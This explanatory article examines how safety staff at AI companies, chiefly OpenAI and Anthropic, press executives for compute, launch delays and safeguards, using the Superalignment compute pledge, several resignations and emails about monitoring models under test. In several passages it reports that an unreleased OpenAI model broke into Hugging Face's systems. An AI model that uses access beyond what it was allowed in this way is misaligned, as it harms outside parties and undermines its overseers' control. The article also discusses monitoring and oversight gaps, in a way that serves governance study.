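# How safety staff at AI companies press leadership for more safety work, and why they often fail

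## Who asks for more safety work, and who decides

AI companies employ safety staff to find, measure or reduce the harm their models could do. These staff include researchers who study whether a model follows its makers' intentions (a field called alignment), testers who check it for dangerous abilities, and engineers who protect it from theft. Safety teams have to ask executives for more computing power, staff or testing time. Executives also decide whether to release a model when tests find a problem.

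These requests matter most at companies that develop frontier models, the most capable models at a given time. Much of the public evidence comes from two of these companies: OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which was founded by former OpenAI employees and makes the Claude models. Here, "leadership" means the executives who respond to the requests. They report to a board of directors.

### From training run to release

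Leadership divides the company's compute, the processing capacity for training, testing and running models, well before a large training run starts. Every team wants more of it, and a chip that is serving customers or training the next model cannot run a safety experiment at the same time. Money for salaries is also limited, so hiring another product engineer leaves less for the testing team. Much of what safety staff want therefore depends on budget decisions that leadership makes before the model is finished.

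Training usually has two phases. In pretraining, the model learns to predict enormous amounts of text and other data. This can take thousands of chips weeks or months. In post-training, engineers train the model further with worked examples and with reinforcement learning, which rewards it for successful answers or actions. Leadership can hold back a run in either phase. In August 2026, OpenAI paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it strengthened safeguards, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

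Testing begins during training and intensifies before release. Several developers publish a safety framework, a policy stating which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what it will do when it finds them. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), staff run automated tests for abilities in biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research. They put the results into a Capabilities Report, which goes to an internal Safety Advisory Group. The group can ask for a "deep dive", a slower study that may involve outside experts or laboratory work. If the model has reached a level the company calls High, staff also write a Safeguards Report on how severe harm could occur, the protections in place and the risk that remains. The group then recommends release, further checks or stronger protections.

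OpenAI says it relies on tests it can repeat quickly, with deeper studies at intervals, partly because its releases have sped up. The group is also supposed to keep its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible". A tester who wants three more weeks is therefore asking for an exception to that pace.

A company's staff may already be using a model before its public release, and this internal use is much harder for outsiders to observe than the release. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, note that developers increasingly use highly capable models internally to automate AI research, with limited external oversight. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) cites earlier research suggesting that companies may largely lack internal governance for decisions about internal use. If so,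 a safety researcher who objects to such use may have no scheduled meeting at which to say so.

Executives decide whether to release a model at all three companies compared here. At OpenAI, the decision falls to the chief executive or a delegate, who may accept the remaining risk and is also responsible for resourcing the safety work. The advisory group cannot block or delay a release without leadership's consent, though the board can reverse leadership's decision. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, judge whether the risk assessment is adequate and what it means for development and deployment. They inform the board and an outside trust afterwards, and need advance approval from both only when the argument for going ahead relies heavily on the risk that other developers'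 models pose anyway. At Amazon, senior leadership reviews the tests and decides whether to go ahead. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives Amazon 10% on whether it has designated people who can advise and challenge management on risk.

These rules change. In May 2026, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) still called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of the company's approach to the most serious risks. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that by August the company was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, after an unreleased OpenAI model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

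### What safety staff ask for

A safety request is a request to leadership for resources, a delay, a safeguard or a change of strategy, made for safety reasons. The example of a hypothetical company three months from launching a new model shows how much these requests can differ.

- Resources: the head of a six-person team that studies deception in models asks for four more researchers and 5% of the company's chips for the coming year.
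- Delay: testers see late signs that the model can plan a cyberattack, and ask to move the launch by three weeks so that outside specialists can check.
- A safeguard or security measure: a security engineer asks that nobody be able to copy the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, without a second person's approval.
- A change of strategy: a senior researcher proposes that the company train nothing more capable until it can tell reliably whether its present model deceives its testers.

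The largest change of strategy, informally called a pivot to safety, moves a company's main effort from making models more capable to making them safe.

These requests differ in what leadership stands to lose and in what an outsider can verify. Leadership knows what it would lose from a three-week delay, and there is a date on which anyone can see whether the delay happened. A share of compute is easier to take back, since leadership can grant it in January and reassign the chips to a product launch in March. A pivot affects revenue, investors and every other team, and it may be hard to say when the company has completed it.

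In practice, these requests overlap. Asking for a safeguard that engineers cannot finish before launch day also means asking for a delay. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, the company may not release a model at the High level until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk. At the next level, Critical, it must halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards and security controls. A tester's finding can therefore cause a delay that the tester never asked for, if leadership accepts the finding.

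Even a company that wants to do this work can find it hard to fund. Anthropic concedes in its policy that work to reduce risk sometimes requires sacrifices from other teams and can conflict with its short-term aims of keeping up with rivals and earning money. It publishes safety goals partly to pressure itself to meet them.

### Channels, from a manager's office to resignation

Employees usually start by talking to a manager, which seldom leaves any public trace. A memo to executives goes further because it puts a name and an argument on record. Where a safety committee exists, it can formally hear the evidence, and OpenAI's advisory group may recommend longer-term investments as well as rule on the model at hand. An employee who writes to the board bypasses the executives. A collective letter is harder to dismiss as one person's grievance. Disclosure to a regulator, a journalist or the public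 takes the dispute outside the company and exposes the employee to dismissal or a lawsuit. Resignation comes last in this order of escalation, but the order is rough, since a researcher who leaves quietly for a university confronts nobody, and a leak from someone who stays can do the company more damage.

Companies also run formal reporting lines. Anthropic's staff can report suspected breaches of its policy anonymously, to more than one possible recipient, and the company promises protection from retaliation. OpenAI lets any employee raise concerns about violations of its framework or about how the company implements it. These lines suit complaints that the company has broken its own rules. The invented team that wants 5% of the chips and the researcher who wants a different strategy aren't alleging a breach, so they have to persuade someone.

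### Voice and exit

*Exit, Voice and Loyalty*, by the economist Albert Hirschman (1970), names two responses open to people who are unhappy with an organisation. They can leave, which he calls exit, or they can try to change it from within by complaint, argument or proposal, which he calls voice. Managers can tell from departures that something is wrong, but they learn little about what. They learn more from voice, but it is harder on the speaker than leaving because it takes time, can bring reprisals, and any gains are shared with colleagues who kept quiet.

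Speaking up and leaving each affect the other. A credible threat to leave can make employees more persuasive, because management risks losing them if it doesn't listen. Management is likely to listen longer to a researcher with rare skills and an offer from a rival than to one it could quickly replace. Employees can also use this threat to back demands unrelated to safety. In November 2023, 738 of OpenAI's 770 employees threatened to move to Microsoft unless the board reinstated the chief executive it had dismissed.

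Carrying out the threat to resign weakens the case for safety work inside the organisation. Hirschman, drawing on examples such as Nigeria's railways and public schools, described voice as "fatally weakened" once the most quality-conscious customers or the most valuable members had gone. Suppose the three members of a ten-person safety team who argue hardest on its behalf resign in the same month. The seven who remain for the next budget meeting are less insistent and have just seen their colleagues argue hard and fail, while the three who left can no longer threaten to resign.

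Safety staff who resign because they fear a catastrophe remain exposed to it, unlike the emigrants and settlers Hirschman wrote about, who could stop caring what happened to the places they left. That exposure gives safety staff a reason to resign publicly, and Hirschman observed that a spectacular exit is close to voice.

Over a few days in September 2026, people at both Anthropic and OpenAI raised safety concerns. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, announced that he was leaving and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly backed the warning but stayed, adding that he believed the company was trying its best. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly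 at full speed for much longer. Pachocki is a senior executive, so the people who decide are sometimes worried too.

### What to record about a case

It is easy to read too much into statements like these, so it helps to ask what the person or group requested, through which channel, how leadership answered, and what the company then delivered. Coxon's channel was a resignation with a public post, but Axios quotes an accusation and a reason for leaving, not a specific request that Anthropic's executives had turned down. The resignation is therefore good evidence of dissent, but little evidence that executives refused a request.

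The last two questions need different evidence. An email can establish what an executive promised, but confirming that the team got the chips takes usage records or, failing those, the word of people on the team. In the best-known case, OpenAI publicly promised in 2023 to give a fifth of its compute to research on controlling future systems, but people close to the team say it did not receive the promised share.

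Once the answers are in, a case has one of four outcomes:

- refused;
- promised but not delivered;
- granted;
- granted and later reversed.

The recorded outcome of a request can depend on when an observer checks it. If the invented team receives its chips in spring and loses them in autumn, an observer in June will record a success and an observer in December a reversal. Observers also need a rule for unanswered requests. If nobody answers a request for delay before launch day, the effect is a refusal, whatever leadership intended. Recording a request as "granted" doesn't show that the request caused the measure, since the company may have planned it before anyone asked.

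### Why nobody can calculate a success rate

The share of refusals among the known cases is not a reliable measure of how often safety staff fail, because refused requests may become public more or less often than granted ones.

Two companies can have the same public record even if one refuses far more of its safety staff's requests. In an invented example, the safety staff at each company make 100 requests in a year. The first company grants 80 and refuses 20. Half of the refusals reach the press, because disappointed people leave and talk, but only one in twenty of the granted requests does. The public sees ten refusals and four granted requests. The second company grants 20 and refuses 80. Its staff fear for their jobs, so only one refusal in eight gets out, and its press office publicises one granted request in five. The public again sees ten refusals and four granted requests.

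The general relation is short:

public refusals ÷ public successes = (all refusals ÷ all successes) × (p ÷ q)

Here p is the chance that a refusal becomes public, and q is the chance that a granted request does. Outsiders can observe only the left-hand side. To calculate the true ratio, they would also need p ÷ q, which is 10 at the first company and 0.625 at the second, but they have no good way to estimate it for a real company. Resignations, leaks and lawsuits raise p, while confidentiality agreements and fear of retaliation lower it. Announcements of new safeguards raise q only if they mention that an employee had asked for them, which companies have little reason to do.

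Counts of requests miss any researcher who didn't ask because they expected a refusal. Decisions about internal use leave especially little trace. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* describes the factors behind them as far less well known than those behind public releases. A single well-documented case can still show how a particular executive answered a request, and sometimes why. Measuring how often requests succeed would require the companies' own logs of what staff asked for and what happened, including requests that managers settled quickly.

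## What departing staff say they asked for

The fullest public account of refused safety requests comes from people close to OpenAI's Superalignment team. The company set up the team in July 2023 to work out how to control AI systems far more capable than people. Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder and the chief scientist, led it with Jan Leike, the head of alignment. By the end of May 2024, both men had resigned and OpenAI had dissolved the team.

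Most other well-known staff who left gave less detail. They objected to a company's culture or to the race between companies, often without naming anything they had asked for and failed to get.

### The Superalignment team's requests for chips

In OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), Leike and Sutskever announced that the company would dedicate "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to superalignment over the next four years. Their plan depended on that compute because they wanted to build a model that could do alignment research roughly as well as a human, then run it on a vast scale to help align far more capable systems. They also planned to train misaligned models on purpose, to confirm that their methods would catch the worst faults. Leike said at the time that 20% "is not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’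 AI* (2023).

OpenAI gave its research teams compute budgets that it reassessed every quarter, and between reviews a team with a new project could ask for "flex" compute beyond its budget. About six people familiar with the safety team's work told Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, that the quarterly budget gave the team far less than the promised share and that leadership routinely rejected its flex requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, passed on the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was among those who took part in the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn.

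This is unusually complete for a public account of a safety request. It includes who asked, what they wanted, which channel they used, who decided and what the answer was. OODA Loop relays a similar account from a member of the team, who said that OpenAI often denied requests for even a fraction of the promised compute. That person may also have been one of Kahn's sources, so the two reports may not be independent.

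Neither report gives the number of requests, their size, or how often leadership refused other teams. The refusal rate for other teams matters most, because if leadership refused most flex requests from every research group at OpenAI in the same months, the refusals would show that chips were scarce, not that executives ranked safety below other work. Scarcity is a weaker excuse here than usual, though, because OpenAI had promised this work a share in advance, and a reserved share is only useful when chips are scarce.

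The team did get some research done, and in December 2023 it published experiments in which a less powerful model successfully controlled a more powerful one. One of Kahn's sources said the shortage held up its more ambitious ideas. It is hard to know what those ideas would have produced, but a company that refuses a request like this mostly loses the research its staff would have done.

### What "20% of the compute secured to date" commits a company to

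The promise was vague enough to cause a dispute even between people acting in good faith. One of Kahn's sources said there were never clear rules for calculating the 20%. The team didn't know whether to expect 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or perhaps 1% or 2% a year at first and most of it in the fourth.

All of these readings start from a fixed base. "Secured to date" refers to the compute that OpenAI had lined up by July 2023, so the promised amount stays the same while the company grows. Take an invented company that has 1,000 chips on the day it makes such a promise and doubles its stock every year. A fifth of the original stock is 200 chips. In the first year this is 20% of everything the company has, but by the fourth year, when it has 8,000 chips, it is 2.5%. If the stock grows by a factor of g each year, then after t years the fixed amount has shrunk to this share of the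 total:

share = 20% ÷ gᵗ

The table covers the invented company's four years. The figures in brackets are the safety team's share of all the company's chips that year. The last row gives the total in chip-years, where one chip-year is one chip running for one year.

| Year | All chips | A fifth of all chips, each year | A fifth of the original chips, each year | 5% of the original chips, each year | 1% of the original chips for three years, then 17% |
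|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 200 (20%) | 200 (20%) | 50 (5%) | 10 (1%) |
| 2 | 2,000 | 400 (20%) | 200 (10%) | 50 (2.5%) | 10 (0.5%) |
| 3 | 4,000 | 800 (20%) | 200 (5%) | 50 (1.3%) | 10 (0.3%) |
| 4 | 8,000 | 1,600 (20%) | 200 (2.5%) | 50 (0.6%) | 170 (2.1%) |
| Total | 15,000 | 3,000 (20%) | 800 (5.3%) | 200 (1.3%) | 200 (1.3%) |

OpenAI's wording doesn't support reading the pledge as a fifth of all its compute, including chips it had yet to buy, but a casual reader of the news in 2023 could easily have expected that much. The South China Morning Post described the pledge as 20% of the compute that OpenAI "has secured over the next four years", which sounds as if it might include future purchases. In the example, a fifth of all the compute comes to 3,000 chip-years, while the two least generous readings come to 200.

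It is also unclear whether "secured" includes chips that are under contract but not yet running. If a company has 1,000 chips running and a contract for 500 more, a fifth is 300 chips if the contract counts and 200 if it doesn't. In its announcement, OpenAI gave neither a number of chips nor a rule for counting them.

Putting most of the compute in the final year makes the promise nearly impossible to enforce. The hypothetical company could give its safety team ten chips for three years and still claim to be on schedule. OpenAI dissolved the Superalignment team before its first year was over.

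All of Kahn's sources agreed that the team never received close to 20% of the compute secured by July 2023. OpenAI therefore failed to keep the pledge as Leike's team had most reason to read it. It is less clear whether it also fell short of 5% a year. daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent* summarises a New Yorker investigation as finding that the team received 1–2% of compute. This is second-hand, and the summary omits what the percentage is a share of. If it is a share of OpenAI's compute at the time, and that total had doubled since the pledge, 2% would be 4% of the original stock. That is not far below 5%, but it is only a fifth of what a yearly 20% would have provided.

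OpenAI could also have argued that chips other groups used to work on aligning superintelligence counted towards the total. It had promised the compute to that problem, and said in its announcement that it expected "many teams" to contribute. Kahn's sources were describing one team's allocation, so their evidence doesn't rule out such use by other groups. Still, OpenAI called that team its chief bet on basic research in the same announcement, and it would be odd to fulfil the pledge mainly through other teams.

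In this case the company did not deliver what it had promised, though the size of the shortfall is in some doubt. Leike and Sutskever had put their own names to the promise's vague wording. If it had stated a number of chips for each quarter, they could have pointed to that number when the first quarter's budget fell short.

### Leike's resignation and OpenAI's reply

Leike announced his resignation in May 2024, a few days after Sutskever's. In posts on X, he wrote that safety culture and processes had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He added that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that its research was getting harder to do. He also complained more broadly that he had disagreed with leadership about the company's core priorities for quite some time, until they reached a breaking point (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized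 ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*).

Leike made a specific complaint about compute, which OpenAI's allocation records could confirm or refute. He also complained more generally that the company cared too much about products, which no record could settle because the answer depends on how much care a reader thinks the risk deserves.

Sutskever, by contrast, wrote when he left that he was confident OpenAI would build artificial general intelligence (AGI) that was safe and beneficial. The company defines AGI as autonomous systems able to do most economically valuable work. Nothing in his statement suggested a dispute over chips. He was also less well placed than Leike to describe the team's last months. According to Kahn's sources, he had not helped direct it since November 2023, when he and other board members voted to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, who soon returned.

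These sources disagreed about how that episode affected the team's compute. Five said that the shortage got worse afterwards, while another said that the team had been short from the start. A shortage that began in the summer of 2023 can't have been a response to Sutskever's vote in November, and would suggest that leadership had never given the pledge much priority. A sharp worsening after the vote would fit the loss of a powerful sponsor, or resentment towards him. Both accounts could be true if an existing shortage got worse after the vote. The sources also told Kahn that Sutskever was the only team member with enough standing in the company to argue successfully for its compute, which would mean that the team's budget had always depended on his influence.

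After Leike left, OpenAI told the rest of the team, which had numbered about 25 people, that it was disbanding the group and moving them elsewhere in the company. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, publicly thanked Leike and wrote that safety work had to keep rising "to match the stakes of each new model". They wanted rigorous testing, strong security and a tight feedback loop in which lessons from real models would guide the next step. In the passages Kahn quotes, they don't dispute the refusals or mention the 20%.

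Kahn reads Altman and Brockman's reply as a preference for testing models under development over theoretical work on future ones. That would be a valid reason to give a team fewer chips, but the Superalignment team's work was experimental too. Its plan called for training and testing models, and its December paper reported an experiment. The disagreement was probably more about how many resources to devote to systems that did not yet exist than about theory versus practice. Altman and Brockman replied after the team had ended, so their reply cannot establish why McGrew or Murati turned down a request months earlier.

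### From Anthropic's founders to the OpenAI departures of 2024–25

OpenAI had lost safety-minded staff before. In 2020 and 2021 a group of employees left and founded Anthropic, which has repeatedly emphasised safety, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*. Starting a rival is strong evidence that they wanted to run an AI company differently, but it doesn't show that OpenAI's leadership had refused a specific request. Founders may also be motivated by the chance to run a company as well as by conviction.

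Whatever their reasons for leaving, the founders now decide on training runs and releases themselves, which no memo to an executive could have achieved. Their own safety staff bring requests to them. Their company also gave later leavers somewhere to go. Fortune (2024) reported that Leike joined Anthropic after resigning, as did OpenAI cofounder John Schulman, and that Sutskever started his own company. When safety staff leave like this, safety work weakens at their old company but may strengthen at their new one.

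Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance, joined OpenAI in 2022 and quit in April 2024. Kahn quotes him as saying that he had gradually lost trust in the leadership's ability to handle AGI responsibly. No single decision could have confirmed or refuted that judgement. In *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024), he came closer to describing something that staff had wanted and could not get. He spoke of a "chilling effect" on colleagues who tried to publish research on the risks of AGI, and of the growing influence of communications and lobbying staff over what was fit to publish. Researchers can ask for permission to publish, but the article names no paper that OpenAI blocked and no executive who blocked one, so his complaint cannot be traced to a specific refusal.

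He also complained about a change of strategy. As he described the plan in 2022, companies would evaluate the long-term risks of AGI and make voluntary commitments about dangerous thresholds, and the results would become a model for legislation. In August 2024 OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a California bill to regulate the developers of the most powerful models. Kokotajlo called this "in some sense" a betrayal of the plan. He and another former colleague, William Saunders, wrote to the bill's sponsor that OpenAI's complaints did "not seem in good faith".

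Saunders, who had worked on the Superalignment team, resigned in February 2024 and at first declined to explain why. An outsider classifying his departure that spring would have had no stated reason to use, and the August letter criticizes the company's lobbying after he had left. The company's exit agreements restricted what departing staff could say, so silence on leaving is poor evidence that someone was content there.

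Kokotajlo also gave an often-repeated estimate that about 30 people at OpenAI had been working on AGI safety and that about 16 remained by August 2024, a loss of about 47%. By October, Fortune was writing that around half of OpenAI's "safety-focused staff" had left, but that description covers more people than he had counted. His estimate covered only the group concerned with future, more powerful systems, and he acknowledged that others at the company worked on the safety of current models. Some of those who had lost their team were doing similar work elsewhere in OpenAI.

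Kokotajlo thought people were "individually giving up", although he could not speak to everyone's reasons for leaving. An OpenAI spokesperson told Goldman that the company was proud of its record of providing the most capable and safest systems, believed in its scientific approach to risk, and considered rigorous debate crucial. The spokesperson did not address publishing or staff numbers in that reply.

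Miles Brundage, the senior adviser for AGI readiness, left in October 2024. He worked on governance and on how prepared the world was for AGI. PC Gamer's *Shifting corporate priorities, Superalignment, and safeguarding humanity* quotes his explanation. He wrote that AI would probably be less safe and beneficial than it could be unless people made "a concerted effort", and that he thought he could be more effective outside the company. These reasons suggest that he saw limits to what he could do inside, but they don't include a proposal that leadership had rejected.

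OpenAI also disbanded the AGI Readiness team. The Obsolete Newsletter interpreted the two events together as part of a continuing shift away from the company's original safety-focused mission. Rosie Campbell, who had worked with Brundage, later resigned too, and named his departure and the end of the team among her reasons. Her resignation fits Hirschman's account of how exit weakens the voice of those who stay, but one person's reasons can't establish how common the pattern is.

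According to sources cited in Fortune's article on Brundage's departure, OpenAI gave staff just nine days to test the safety of GPT-4o before launch. That may well have been too little time, but Fortune didn't report how much staff had requested. Leadership may have refused a longer test, or nobody may have formally asked for one.

Steven Adler, another OpenAI safety researcher, announced in January 2025 that he had left. He was alarmed by the pace of AI development and described the race towards AGI as a risky gamble. His objection was general. OpenAI's executives could have granted a request to slow the company's own part in the race, but not one to end the race among all companies.

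### The departures of February 2026

In February 2026 Mrinank Sharma resigned from Anthropic, where he had led the Safeguards Research team. Intelligibberish's *The People Paid to Keep AI Safe Are Quitting in Droves* (2026) quotes his published letter, which warns that "the world is in peril" from AI and bioweapons but also from a series of interconnected crises. The article calls the letter deliberately ambiguous about specifics. The letter is very weak evidence that Anthropic refused a request from him, because a person can believe that the world is in danger and leave an employer that has agreed to everything he asked for.

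Other people left AI companies within days of Sharma. Zoë Hitzig, a researcher at OpenAI, resigned with a New York Times essay under a title accusing the company of repeating Facebook's mistakes, and two cofounders of Elon Musk's xAI left within 24 hours of each other. Barrett (2026), in *AI safety shake-up*, described the week as one when people tasked with building safety guardrails publicly quit. That description fits Sharma well, but it less clearly fits the xAI cofounders, who may have left for any number of reasons. Lists like this make a trend look larger by grouping people with different jobs and different grievances.

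Future Humanism (2026) places the closing of OpenAI's Mission Alignment team in the same week of upheaval. OpenAI had already closed its Superalignment and AGI Readiness teams. If a closed team's members keep their projects and chips, little may change except who they report to. But a team usually has a leader who can argue for it when executives divide the budget. Once its members are scattered through other groups, they must persuade managers who have their own targets to meet. Closing a team need not end its research, since Kokotajlo said some former Superalignment researchers carried on with similar work. He didn't say whether they had as much compute as before.

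### Coxon, and the colleagues who agreed with him

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 attracted far more attention than most. He was a pretraining researcher, so he worked on making models more capable and was not on the safety staff. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, the last four months at Anthropic.

None of the seven short posts in which Coxon set out his case mentions a request that an executive had refused. Of his two employers, he wrote that many people at OpenAI had not deeply absorbed what was at stake for civilisation, while people at Anthropic understood the stakes but had locked themselves into a race because they believed nobody else would act responsibly. He considered this a gamble that a private company had no business launching. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, points out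 that Coxon found the safety work at both companies inadequate to the pressure on it but did not call it fake.

Coxon told Axios, according to Mint, that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors. He worried that competitive pressure might later lead people in a hurry to skip steps in the oversight process. Because he was predicting a failure, his departure may not count as a failed attempt to get more safety work.

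He thought agreements between American companies on the pace of development had become more feasible after the break-in at Hugging Face, and he suggested that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on improving capabilities. He also urged researchers at the companies to call for different conditions. He addressed these requests to governments, the industry and his peers. Anthropic's leadership could have supported the requests but could not have carried them out alone.

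The reaction of two people who stayed at Anthropic was more unusual than the resignation. Hubinger, the alignment science lead, endorsed the warning and put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He also said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to find one.

Samuel Marks, who leads the company's Cognitive Oversight team, responded with his own thread, writing in a personal capacity (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*). Marks said that researchers could not yet reliably align these systems and had only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior". He said companies carry on because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors.

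Coxon is harder to dismiss as a disappointed ex-employee because of Hubinger and Marks, who led relevant research, still worked for the company, and had more to lose than to gain by embarrassing it. Hubinger's estimate was also less unusual than it may sound. Nolan compares it with a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers, in which the typical respondent put the chance that advances in AI would cause extinction or a similarly severe outcome at 5%, and at 10% when the question specified humans losing control of advanced systems.

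Neither man said that Anthropic had turned down a request of his. Hubinger probably wouldn't have said the company was trying its best if it had kept refusing him compute. The lack of a plan for superintelligence may mean that nobody knows how to make one, however much compute the alignment team has.

Marks also wrote that the more senior an employee is, the more concerned they are. If this is right, it counts against a common explanation for why safety staff fail, which is that leaders don't understand the danger. Coxon similarly wrote that he heard executives and senior researchers express fear in private that they toned down for the press. Another warning from a researcher won't make leaders who are already afraid change course. To persuade them, the researcher would need to answer their belief that a less careful rival will gain if they stop.

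### Robinson's case against OpenAI's culture

David Robinson left OpenAI around the start of October 2026, after three and a half years. He had helped draft the Preparedness Framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 frontier model launches, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*.

Robinson's essay in The Atlantic, *I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken*, attacks iterative deployment, OpenAI's practice of releasing systems in steps and strengthening safeguards when problems appear. He argued that a company that learns from failures must keep having them, and that each failure may do more damage as the models improve. NDTV Profit describes his objection as a cultural one that another safety rule or policy would not resolve. Business Today quotes him as saying that people needed "to look deeper than specific rules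 or new laws".

In WBOI's interview *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture* (2026), Robinson said the method had worked well for chatbots. But newer models could act in the world, and he thought the care they required had increased greatly even in the past few months. He wanted safeguards like those at a commercial airport, where a mechanic can check the wrong box after a bad night's sleep and other protections still prevent a disaster. He said OpenAI was not "in the right ballpark".

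Mint's *'No place to grow artificial minds'* reports two changes that Robinson called urgent. He said AI companies should draw more on the safety expertise of other fields. Before anyone builds models significantly more capable than today's, he said, researchers need new science to ensure those models will make safe choices when nobody is watching. The second change would be an enormous request to OpenAI's executives, because it would delay the next generation of models for an unknown time. Robinson proposed both changes for the industry in an essay he published after resigning, and didn't present them as requests that leadership had refused. His experience makes him a strong witness to how OpenAI prepared its launches, but his departure doesn't show that he made a request that failed.

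OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the company was keeping its models' abilities within limits it could handle safely. When it needed to slow down, he said, it paused training or held models back. Voice of Sikkim's *David Robinson OpenAI Resignation* gives a fuller version of the reply, in which Pusateri also listed tighter security in research and testing environments, more work with outside evaluators and better real-time monitoring.

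The reply has some substance. Days before the essay appeared, OpenAI had cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model performed poorly in alignment tests, so its leaders were not ignoring every warning. But Robinson's argument was about how the company finds out that it needs to slow down. If it learns this from incidents, a sincere promise to pause when necessary is part of the approach he was criticising. OpenAI would answer him better by showing that it had identified a serious danger in advance and stopped before anything went wrong. The cancelled release may be such a case, since the warning came from a test rather than an accident.

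Robinson also said that stronger incentives for safety would have to come from outside the companies. After three and a half years working on safety inside one, he had apparently concluded that persuading its leaders would not be enough.

### What a leaver is in a position to know

People who resign are the best source on their own motives, and what they gave up can make them more credible. Coxon said that he left Anthropic after four months, before the six required for any of his equity to vest, so he had nothing to gain from the company's valuation. Kahn's sources stayed anonymous because they feared for their jobs or for equity they already held. Robinson disclosed that he had hired a public relations firm, though he said that going public was his own choice. The firm's involvement is a reason to expect a polished presentation, but it doesn't make his account of OpenAI's launches less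 accurate. Resigning at a personal sacrifice shows that someone holds a belief firmly, but the belief can still be wrong.

Departing staff can also establish the order of events, which sometimes corrects an oversimplified account of why they left. Kokotajlo said that his concerns began, and that he was already thinking of leaving, before the failed attempt to remove Altman in November 2023, after which the board lost three members who had focused on AGI safety. He said that this "sealed the deal". People can misremember the order of events once they have decided to leave, so a dated request or a message from the time is better evidence than a recollection.

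Departing staff are much less reliable on why executives acted as they did. Kokotajlo said it felt as though Altman and Brockman had been consolidating power, but conceded that he had no access to what was happening behind the scenes. The Superalignment researchers knew that McGrew had turned them down, but not why. He might have done so because there were too few chips, because he doubted that the research would work, because a product needed the capacity, or because the team had lost goodwill over Sutskever's vote. These reasons would look much the same to the team, but they call for different remedies. A stronger research proposal could help against an executive's doubts, but against a product deadline, only a share of compute that other teams can't take would protect the work.

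People who left also can't establish how typical their experience was. By August 2024, 14 of the roughly 30 people in Kokotajlo's count had left OpenAI, and only a few of their reasons are public. Of the 16 or so who remained, some may have received what they asked for, some may have stopped asking, and others may have thought they could do more good by staying.

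## Emails and reports of warnings to executives

Staff who emailed a warning before an incident wrote it without hindsight, so readers can compare it with later events. Readers can then ask whether staff foresaw the failure that occurred and whether the measure they wanted would have prevented it.

### The emails about monitoring models under test

Months before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, two employees emailed top executives with concerns that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives answered that the tests had to move as quickly as possible to release the models on time. The employees said that OpenAI then added no security protocols. Sheera Frenkel, Dustin Volz and Dylan Freedman reported the exchange in the New York Times on 29 September 2026. The Straits Times also ran the story, as *OpenAI ignored employees who warned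 it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026).

"Ignored" is slightly too strong, because the executives replied and gave a reason. That makes the case more informative than the Superalignment team's requests for chips, where the researchers never learned why leadership refused. The reporters saw the warning messages themselves, but they relied on the two employees for the claim that no new protocols followed, and those employees might not have known about every change in the company.

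In the Times report, which DT Next printed in full, employees say that Greg Brockman, the president, and Dane Stuckey, the chief information security officer, made many of the day-to-day security decisions, and that Sam Altman was not closely involved. The reporters don't name the executives who answered the emails, so attributing the reply to Brockman or Stuckey would be a guess.

Two employees also said that colleagues had spent months raising concerns about testing, and had asked about vulnerabilities in software that OpenAI used to manage day-to-day safety. The two said the company dismissed the questions or acted too slowly.

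Drew Pusateri, the OpenAI spokesperson, replied that the company took security concerns seriously, had internal channels for reporting them and had acted immediately on flaws that outside researchers found. He also acknowledged "a need to move faster" on security. Employees had already written to top executives and been told that the schedule came first, so having internal channels doesn't address their complaint.

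Some outside researchers also disputed that OpenAI had acted immediately. When the security firm Hacktron showed in July that it could break into OpenAI's systems, Stuckey wrote that it was "pretty sad" the firm's researchers had gone to such lengths. He later apologised, and OpenAI paid them $6,500. Patrick Wardle of the Objective-See Foundation, a nonprofit that studies security, said his team's report of a flaw exposing users' chat logs languished until he contacted Stuckey and friends at the company directly. He said they were responsive, so the report may have stalled before it reached anyone senior. These accounts make a slow or defensive response to the two employees' emails more believable, though they don't confirm what happened.

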